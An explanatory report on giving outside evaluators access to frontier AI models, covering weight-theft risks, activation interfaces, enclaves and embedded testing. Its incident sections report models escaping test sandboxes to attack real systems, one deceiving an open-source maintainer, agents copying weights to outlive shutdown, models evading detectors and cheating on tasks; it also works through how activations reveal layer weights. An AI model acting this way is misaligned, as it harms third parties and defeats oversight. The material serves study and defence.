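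| The model treats two groups differently on these questions | Yes, with enough paired questions | Nothing |
| Failures in ordinary use are rarer than a given rate | Only if the tests resemble real use and the model treats them alike | Data on real use, and a check for evaluation awareness |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | No | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning |
| The model would behave the same if it did not suspect a test | No | Editing traces or steering |
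| The model reached a decision for the reason it gave | No | Experiments on its activations |
| The developer kept the test questions out of training | No | Training data and records |
| The model has no hidden trigger | No | An understanding of the whole model that nobody yet has |

The claim that a model cannot do something matters most when a company wants to release the model with fewer safeguards. Fine-tuning strengthens the evidence for this claim, because a model that still fails after training on a correct example is less likely to be holding back. But training can also teach the model the answers to a test. In the UK game, training on one example raised most models to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves. For open-ended work such as scientific research, an auditor may not be able to write a correct example.

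Two audits could both report "no evidence of sandbagging", one after a week of prompting and the other after fine-tuning a helpful-only version of the model. The second result would be much stronger evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish what access they had and which methods they used, which a company could agree to without giving auditors any more access.

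## What could go wrong when outsiders are let in

Companies limit outside access partly because they fear theft, leaks and tampering. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts these fears into seven categories with the help of 39 experts, some from leading AI companies. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. It rates how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. It describes the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and many of its examples have nothing to do with evaluators.

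The paper puts reading activations and reading weights in a single row, with a high risk of model theft. That rating is right for weights but not for activations, because having the activations does not let anyone run the model. Combining the two makes a request to read activations look as dangerous as a request to download the model.

| What outsiders get | What could go wrong | What the company can still do |
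|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief runs the model anywhere, removes its refusals and passes it on | Nothing |
| Activations and gradients | A rival learns about the model's design, or an attacker finds ways around its refusals | Stop further access |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Someone uses the model to do harm, or the model does harm during a test | Switch off the version |
| Information about training | A rival copies the methods | Sue |

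### Stolen weights and copied layers

The clearest case of research access leading to the loss of a model is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta sent the model's weight files to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. None of the cases in the RUSI paper involves an evaluator stealing a closed model's weights, but the paper notes that companies disclose few incidents.

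They also cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that documented dozens of ways to attack weights. Since then, theft by the model itself has also become a possibility. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the advice identifies the copying of model weights as a particular concern, because an agent that copied itself elsewhere could keep running after its operators shut it down.

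Evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights because they can run the same experiments with de facto white-box access. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure hardware, environments that block exports, session logs and staff screening.

Activations reveal something about the weights. In the toy model with five tokens, an outsider who sees only the logits can recover the last layer, *W*, only up to an unknown transformation. If she also sees the hidden vector *h*, she can recover *W* exactly. For example, "mug" scores 1 when *h* is (2, 1) and 3 when *h* is (1, 3). Solving 2*a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + 3*b* = 3 gives her (0, 1), the true row for "mug". For a model with a width of 4,096, she would need about 4,096 tokens of text, or several pages.

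Earlier layers do more than one multiplication, so she could not solve for them this way. She would have to train an imitation of each layer on large numbers of its inputs and outputs. A company can make that much harder by releasing a limited number of activations from only a few layers.

An evaluator can also use gradients to find inputs that get around a model's refusals, and those inputs may work for any customer of the public model. The company therefore needs a rule about who hears of a weakness first and how long the company has to fix it.

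The RUSI paper rates write access, including fine-tuning, as the most dangerous kind overall, because someone could insert a backdoor that affects every later user. The backdoor would reach those users only if the company deployed the copy the evaluator had altered. The company can avoid this by running the evaluator's experiments on a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

### Trade secrets and staff who leave

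Outside access can expose a company's methods even if nobody steals its model. The paper gives its high ratings for this hazard to training data and methods, which a competitor could use to build a similar model. An evaluator with AL3 access could therefore leak more through the documents she receives than through activations.

The paper's examples involve an employee and a contractor. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and trade-secret theft over information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains AI models. The same year, Business Insider reported that a contractor had left an open folder online with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues mention no sign that anyone misused it.

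Evaluators' staff may also leave to join a rival of the company they tested, and nobody can delete what they remember. The paper does not treat this as a separate hazard and gives no example of it. The closest remedy in the paper is a non-compete clause, but evaluators are useful partly because they can compare companies, which they could not do if testing one company barred them from testing the next.

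Some outside evaluators already hold confidential information from competing companies. In 2026 the security-testing firm Irregular was working for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it held confidential knowledge about all three. The companies' own researchers know far more, and they sometimes move to competitors. Jan Leike, for example, had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic in 2024.

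Much of what an evaluator learns also goes out of date quickly. Details of GPT-6 Astra's classifiers, for example, would have lost much of their value when the model's successor came out. Training methods stay useful longer, which is a reason to show them only to evaluators whose conclusions depend on them.

Anthropic has accepted a good deal of this risk. In September 2026, it announced an agreement that lets METR read a wide range of Anthropic's transcripts and question its employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and METR is using it to investigate accidents in another evaluator's tests.

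### Stolen logins to less guarded versions

A model without classifiers or refusals is useful to criminals as well as evaluators. A criminal could steal an evaluator's login or use an account that the company forgot to close. In a similar case, Google reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen login tokens from Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, and used them to take large volumes of data from the Salesforce accounts that customers had connected to the chatbot.

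A stolen login to a current model could be valuable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network with strong defences. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI cautions that the network had no security staff to respond, that one standard protection was off and that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

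If a login is stolen, the company can still log every request and cut off the account because it runs the model itself, which it could not do if the weights were stolen. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why monitoring requests may not be enough. Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills generate traffic that looks like an attack, and existing monitoring tools flag most of it. A thief who used their account to hack someone would look much like them. Logins that expire automatically and work only from approved machines avoid this problem because they do not depend on judging what a request is for.

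### When the test reaches the real internet

During outside tests in the summer of 2026, models caused real damage in two places while trying to complete tasks that testers had set them.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the simulated network and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

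Irregular's tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. Anthropic was able to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation.

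| | AISI's tests | Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the environment | AISI | Irregular |
| Internet access | Deliberately on | On by mistake |
| What the prompt told the models | Which networks were targets, but not how they could use the internet | That they had no internet access |
| Safeguards | The companies' cyber classifiers off | Classifiers and monitoring off for Anthropic's models, which kept their safety training |
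| Known runs that went wrong | 10 of 122 | 7 with Anthropic's models, and others with OpenAI's and Meta's |
| Who noticed first | AISI's security team, about three days after the first incident | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts |

AISI was responsible for the environment and acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agents believed the task had no solution within the rules. This error cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

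Responsibility for the other tests is less clear. Irregular built the environment and gave a fictional target the name of a real website, which it attributes to human error. Anthropic blames the open internet connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were offline, and it says either side could have caught the error by checking the connection or watching the logs. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time for such checks.

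The accounts also differ on how many separate problems there were. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios, and it later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The Record noted that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is consistent with the six runs Anthropic first found among 141,006. Even a rate that low produces incidents when evaluators run many thousands of tests.

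At first Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that nothing was real. In September it partly withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in other companies' models.

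Evaluators cannot rely on a model to notice that a test has gone wrong. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Irregular cut off internet access entirely, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Anthropic now requires partners to meet conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI promised to review its outside testing.

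A test without the internet is less realistic, however, because real attackers use it. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access. A list of approved sites, checked before every run, would preserve some realism, but an evaluator would have to show that the agent could not get around the list.

These accidents have little bearing on whether outsiders should see a model's internals. For these tests, AISI and Irregular needed a model with tools and fewer safeguards, but not its activations or weights. A researcher who studies the activations of a model with no tools cannot cause this kind of accident. Such accidents also happen in companies' own tests, as when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Outside testing does add a second organisation, though, and each may assume that the other has checked the connection.

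### Publishing a detector

Researchers who find a way to detect deception usually publish it, so developers learn what the detector looks for. A developer could then train a model until the detector no longer flagged it, perhaps unintentionally, by including the detector's score in the training reward. OpenAI's experiments with reasoning traces showed that models can learn to evade detection this way.

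Published research might also change how later models behave, because papers and transcripts can end up in their training data. For example, Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can study it, and a later model trained on that transcript might recognise a similar test.

So far there is little evidence that this has happened, partly because it would be hard to distinguish from real improvement. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they notice the test. Even if they do notice it, that would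 not show that publication did the harm, because a model can notice a test without having read about it.

How much evaluators can safely publish depends on the method. A model would have to change its internal computations to fool a probe that reads its activations. Reading a paper about the probe would probably not help it much, since the models OpenAI tested in early 2026 could rarely control even their written reasoning. Training the model against the probe's scores would be a far more effective way to fool the probe. Evaluators can therefore publish how a probe works but keep the trained probe away from the developer's training team.

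The tasks used in behavioural tests need protecting. Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 tasks, publishes 200 chosen at random and keeps the rest private. If a later model misbehaves on 2% of the published tasks and 10% of the private ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably adapted to the published set. The evaluator can check for this only if the developer doesn't keep the private tasks, which is difficult to ensure when they run on the developer's own servers.

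Keeping the methods secret would do more harm than publishing them. Without publication, no outsider could have learned that the probes in the UK sandbagging game also reacted to a harmless model's double negatives.

### The people who already have access

Employees, contractors and cloud providers already handle much of what companies are reluctant to show evaluators. Amazon, for instance, runs Claude in its own data centres and sells access to it through its Bedrock service. The RUSI paper rates access to computing infrastructure as high-risk for stolen logins and for access that continues after it should have ended, and calls it the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Evaluators who study activations through an interface do not need access to that infrastructure.

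The number of extra people matters less than how well they protect what they receive. Suppose 200 insiders can reach a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a leak, whether through malice or a stolen password. The total risk is about 2% a year. Ten equally careful evaluators would add 0.1 percentage points. If weaker security on their own computers made each of them ten times as likely to cause a leak, they would add 1 point, half as much as all the insiders together. If they worked on the company's machines without direct access to the weights, they would add almost nothing to the risk of the weights leaking, though they could still leak what they read.

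These figures are invented, and a company would know its own better than any outsider. But a company that cites the risk of theft as a reason to refuse access should be able to estimate how much an evaluator would add to the risk it already accepts. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get access, which would give both sides a basis for that estimate.

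Contracts can also provide for mistakes discovered later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a company should be able to ask an evaluator, months after a test, whether its runs used a faulty configuration. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for months, and the company's first search missed it. Anthropic found the transcripts in August, while gathering material to show METR.

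## Ways to expose activations without handing over the weights

By running outsiders' experiments for them and sending back the results, a company can let them study a model's activations without giving them the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the broader approach, structured access, and defined it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The developer designs the interaction to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or getting around the limits by modifying or copying it.

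Shevlane argues that a model is both information and a tool, and that nobody can share the information for good uses only. Because the chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, Microsoft researchers published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them the information.

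Shevlane wrote mainly about customers, but he suggested two arrangements for safety research. In one, a researcher uploads a tool that automates her analysis, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. In the other, approved researchers look deeper into the model through an interface and promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild it. He left open how deep they could look before they learned too much.

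### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to find out how much access researchers need. They collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. For each of the 66 remaining papers, they recorded which models the researchers studied and what access they used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

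Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine studied open models and two used a mixture. None relied on an API alone. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so it probably overstates how often researchers can study their own models. Only one of the 18 papers from academics studied a model built by the researchers' own organisation.

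Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" with five features beyond ordinary sampling:

- information about the model, such as its size, its training data and which version is answering
- logits and a choice of sampling methods
- old versions that stay available after new ones come out
- fine-tuning, with details of the method
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

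Activations are not on the list, although the interpretability researchers wanted them most. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", and that an API might provide this in the future but could not yet. The interviewees disagreed about whether a company could hide the raw numbers. One thought a researcher could map where a model stores a piece of information without seeing any activations, while another thought any useful interface would reveal the number and sizes of the model's parts.

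For sensitive access, the report proposes tiers in which more trusted researchers would see more, under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research would decide on each project. The report also suggests that companies could run the research API separately from the commercial one, so that extra security checks would not slow down paying customers.

### How 10,000 tokens can give away a layer

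The interviewees' doubts have a mathematical basis. A linear layer takes a list of *d* numbers and multiplies it by a matrix *A*:

output = *A* × input

If the output also has *d* numbers, *A* contains *d*² unknown weights. Each token for which a researcher sees both the input and the output gives her *d* equations, so *d* tokens give her *d*² equations. That is enough to solve for every weight, provided that no input is a weighted sum of the others.

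Suppose a linear layer of width two multiplies its input by a matrix *A*. A researcher sees it turn (1, 0) into (2, 0) for one token and (1, 1) into (3, 3) for another. The first output is the first column of *A*. Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that (0, 1) would give (1, 3), which is the second column. She now has the whole matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). For larger layers, she puts the inputs in the columns of *X* and the outputs in the columns of *Y*, so that *Y* = *A* × *X*, and computes *A* = *Y* × *X*⁻¹.

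At a width of 10,000, she needs about 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words. Because computers round numbers, she would collect extra tokens and find the best-fitting matrix. She may also find that the inputs never point in some directions. Carlini and colleagues found that the last hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small, which have 768 numbers each, vary in only about 757 independent directions. No amount of text would show how a layer treats the missing directions, but a thief would not need to know, since the model does not use those directions.

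Outsiders who attacked commercial APIs in 2024 extracted nothing beyond the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this limit to what an API lets attackers observe, and rules out the explanation that they overlooked a better method. An interface for activations would change what attackers can observe, so the failure of deeper attacks on today's APIs is no evidence that such an interface would be safe.

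The weights of a full transformer layer are harder to solve for, because the layer does more than one multiplication. But the layer consists of linear pieces with other operations between them, and research tools for open models usually let a researcher record the input and output of each piece. A company therefore has to limit the points it exposes within each layer as well as the number of layers. For example, it could expose only the activations between layers, at every tenth layer.

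### From a fixed menu to the researcher's own code

The most cautious interface would offer a menu of analyses the company has already built. A researcher might type a prompt, choose layer 20 and get back the ten words that the Jacobian lens ranks highest. That output is less than a hundred bytes and reveals almost nothing about the weights. But with this analysis and one that swaps one concept for another, outsiders could run the spider experiment on Claude with their own prompts. The menu covers only questions the company has anticipated, and the researcher has to trust that the company ran the analysis she chose on the model she named.

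A probe endpoint is more flexible. The researcher uploads a probe, which is a list of weights, one for each dimension of the activation. The server multiplies it by each activation and returns one score per token. But if she can upload any probe, she can recover the activations themselves. For example, when the activation is (2, 1), the probe (1, 0) returns 2 and the probe (0, 1) returns 1. With 10,000 dimensions she would need 10,000 probes on the same text, so the company should limit the number of probes per text as well as total requests.

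Alternatively, the server could train the probe. The researcher would send, say, 500 honest and 500 deceptive texts and receive only the probe's accuracy on other texts. Bucknall and Trager point out that she does not need to see the activations to train a probe. But without them, she would find it harder to notice a probe that reacts to something irrelevant, as the probes in the UK sandbagging game reacted to double negatives. An endpoint could instead return the strength of named features, but she would then depend on the company's feature dictionary and its labels.

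A steering endpoint would let an outside researcher test what a pattern does by strengthening or weakening it and reading the text the model then writes. She would learn little about the weights from text alone, but if the endpoint returned logits, she could nudge a layer slightly in each of 10,000 directions and work out how that layer influences the output for one prompt. Misuse is a more immediate concern, since she could weaken a pattern that makes the model refuse. Steering can also reduce refusals by accident, as it did when Anthropic weakened the test-awareness patterns in Claude Mythos Preview. A company should therefore vet users of a steering endpoint as strictly as users of a helpful-only model.

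Researchers get the most freedom when their own code runs beside the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes a service academics have built to do this for open-weight models. A researcher writes her experiment in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI. The NNsight software records the steps as a graph and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose servers already have the model loaded. The servers carry out the steps and return the results she asked for. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to build a compatible service in Europe, where researchers had no equivalent.

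NDIF's users lose nothing by sharing models, because anyone can download them. If a researcher could run code as freely on a closed model, her code could copy out any matrix it could reach. To prevent this, the company would have to check the output and either read the code before running it or permit only approved operations. The researcher would then have to show the company her method.

A company could also let researchers work on its own machines in a room without an internet connection. They could run any analysis and inspect any value, but take away only results that staff had approved. Copying the weights by hand would be impractical, because a single matrix of width 10,000 has 100 million weights, and a researcher writing down one per second would need more than three years. But she could easily memorise the number of layers, which some companies consider secret. The company would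 therefore have to trust the people it admits, as companies did when they gave desks to outside evaluators in 2026.

### Counting the bytes that leave

Some companies limit the total amount of data that can leave a data centre, a defence known as egress limiting. If only 10 GB leaves, no attack can have stolen more than 10 GB, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that uses egress limiting.

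The table compares the amounts for a hypothetical model with 500 billion weights and a width of 10,000, which stores every number in 16 bits (2 bytes).

| What leaves | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score for each of a million tokens | 1 million × 2 bytes | 2 MB |
| One layer's activations for a million tokens | 1 million × 10,000 × 2 bytes | 20 GB |
| Input and output of one linear layer for 10,000 tokens | 10,000 × 2 × 10,000 × 2 bytes | 400 MB |
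| All the weights | 500 billion × 2 bytes | 1 TB |

The activations from one layer in this study take up about 20 GB, a fiftieth of the 1,000 GB that the weights occupy. A cap of 25 GB a day on exports would leave room for the study, but a thief would need 40 days undetected to copy all the weights, so a cap is a good defence against losing the whole model.

The cap does not limit what an outsider can learn from the data she gets. The 400 MB in the third row fit easily under the cap and are enough to determine all 100 million weights of one matrix. The 20 GB in the second row are 50 times as much data, but she cannot use them to solve for a matrix because they come from only one point in the model. A trade secret may be even smaller. The model's width fits in two bytes, and a description of a new training method fits on a page.

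If the researcher's own code writes the output file, the company can't rely on the file's label. A 2 MB file labeled as a million 16-bit probe scores could instead contain a million model weights. The company can reduce this risk by computing the scores with its own code and rounding each one to, say, 16 levels, which also cuts the file to a quarter of its size.

Strict caps also hurt legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the model's answers. Text compresses much further than weights do, so a company could then set a lower cap without turning away customers. A researcher who needs 20 GB of activations would still have to persuade the company to make an exception.

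### Evaluators have secrets too

In every arrangement so far, the company can watch the evaluator work. Evaluators have reason to object, because the company might train its next model on their questions, even by accident, and could train towards the score if it knows how they score answers. Some tests also contain dangerous material, for instance on hacking, that governments do not want to share.

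Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty precisely. Let *P* be the set of things that a party wants to keep private and *R* the set of things that it needs from the other. The two have a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

*R*(evaluator) ∩ *P*(company) and *R*(company) ∩ *P*(evaluator)

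A company may want to hide its model's activations from an evaluator who needs them, and to inspect test code that the evaluator wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues found that proposals for secure access had rarely considered the evaluator's need for secrecy. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, protected their fully private set by testing OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" one, since OpenAI's servers would see every question.

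Evaluators also need to know which model they tested. A company could submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders check whether the tested version is the one being sold without learning anything about the model's design.

### Hardware that attests what ran

Confidential computing addresses both sides' worries with a special chip that creates a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts the memory of programs running inside it. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the machine's operating system cannot read that memory, and the chip disables the debugging tools that could monitor a program. The enclave can also produce a signed proof, called an attestation, of the code it is running.

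Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who distrust each other can rely on this:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
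3. Each party sends the chip a fresh random number, which the signed report has to include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. Each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends in its weights or test questions only if they match.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it came from. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. The parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it is not colluding with the cloud company that owns the machine.

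Each side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let a party black out parts of its code if the software can verify that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The company's reviewers then see most of the evaluator's code and know that the rest cannot leak anything by itself.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this purpose, tried the approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using the open model GPT-2 and a five-row sample of public biology questions. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the run took under two hours, and each party could approve or reject every computation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that also publishes attested results to a public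 registry, where users could check that a model had passed an audit.

In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind test of a closed commercial model. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each put private questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI's questions, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind never saw the questions or the answers.

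Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report qualifies this claim. The team could not rewrite Google's software for running the model entirely in open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code, a limit it knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system and get the same hash, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google owned both the model and the cloud. The pilot's setup protects well against test questions leaking by accident into training data, but it would protect less well against someone at Google who set out to read them.

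### Activations from inside an enclave

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot received the model's answers but none of its activations. In 2026 Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested a setup that also exposes activations. It ran vllm-lens, an interpretability tool from the UK institute, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight high-end chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and sells the service. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) had already examined how to secure such work. Farrell worked at Pour Demain at the time, and Tlaie, then independent, joined later.

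Pour Demain's design lets an evaluator record activations, steer the model, compute gradients for the input, and see which of the model's "experts" (sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens) handled each piece of text. Encryption slowed the interpretability runs by 33% to 38%, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use. A chip normally records the operations for one token and replays them with a single instruction. The interpretability tool copies out activations with small pieces of code that a replay would skip, so the machine has to issue every operation separately and encrypt the messages that carry them.

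That percentage leaves out the slowdown from the tool itself. In Tinfoil's published timings, ordinary inference without encryption took 0.445 seconds, while the interpretability run took 1.567 seconds without encryption and 2.168 with it, nearly five times as long as normal use. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens received, a fivefold increase would bring the cost to $50 per million, which an evaluator could afford for a few million tokens. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better design to recover some of the speed by slowing down only the layers under study.

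An enclave proves that the agreed program ran, but it cannot tell whether the agreed output gives too much away. If the program returns the inputs and outputs of a linear layer for 10,000 tokens, the evaluator can solve for the weights just as easily as before. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to deal with this. It calls its design "de facto glass-box" and has three parts:

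- an enclave that runs the model
- a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that offers analytical signals from inside the model but not its raw weights
- a controlled exit that checks and limits what leaves

The proposal also describes three setups that divide trust differently between the parties, so that companies with different worries might accept one. According to the proposal, the enclaves are ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. The controlled exit will probably be the hardest part to get right, because its designers have to decide how much each kind of signal reveals, and counting bytes does not measure that.

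The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* discusses replacing the human go-between in an audit with a trusted language model running in a trusted box. The model could read both sides' secrets and report only the answer they had agreed to release. It could apply judgement where fixed rules fail, but either side could plant text to mislead it. A wrong answer would be hard to detect because nobody else could see the evidence.

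### What exists in late 2026

| System | Model | What outsiders get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Open-weight models | Results of their own code, including activations | In use |
| Pour Demain's enclave | GLM-5.1 (open) | Activations, steering, input gradients | Tested in 2026 |
| OpenMined's trial with Anthropic | GPT-2 (open) | Test results | Completed in 2024 |
| Google's pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | Answers to secret questions | Completed in 2026 |
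| ICML glass-box design | None | Signals from inside the model, through a controlled exit | On paper |

As of November 2026, no frontier developer appears to offer outsiders an interface to the activations of its closed models. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described grey-box and white-box access as highly limited and at the developer's discretion, and in May Apollo Research (2026) was still asking for it. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that these tend to be only evaluators with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees.

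*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible, but also that less has been built than is possible. The gap is partly technical. Google's pilot ran a small model on a single chip, while a frontier model would need many chips that exchange encrypted data. Trask and colleagues consider the human work the larger obstacle, because legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A simple menu of analyses would need no enclave and little code review, since the company would write all the code itself. Companies that already run such analyses on their own models could offer a menu with far less work than a glass-box facility would take, though they could see the evaluators' questions.

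## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works on a developer's premises or in its systems. No frontier developer has yet built an interface that gives outsiders access to a closed model's activations, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give evaluators desks. Embedded evaluators can read training records, internal test results and incident logs, and question the people who wrote them. Embedding therefore mainly adds outside-the-box information, and the agreement determines whether evaluators also get access to a model's internals.

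### Testing by arrangement, 2023 to mid-2026

METR began partnership testing in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In a typical test, the company gave the evaluator API access shortly before release. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got the final model, the "railfree" version, raw reasoning traces and OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire.

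METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Both sides understood informally that the staff were checking for confidential material, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the test as robust oversight.

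Some of METR's conclusions depended on information OpenAI had shared. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, and it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

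METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved or only better at hiding misbehaviour. METR wrote that evaluators cannot determine which through traditional pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

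By then METR had already done some closer work. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

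In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which they let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning traces and see non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no other editorial control.

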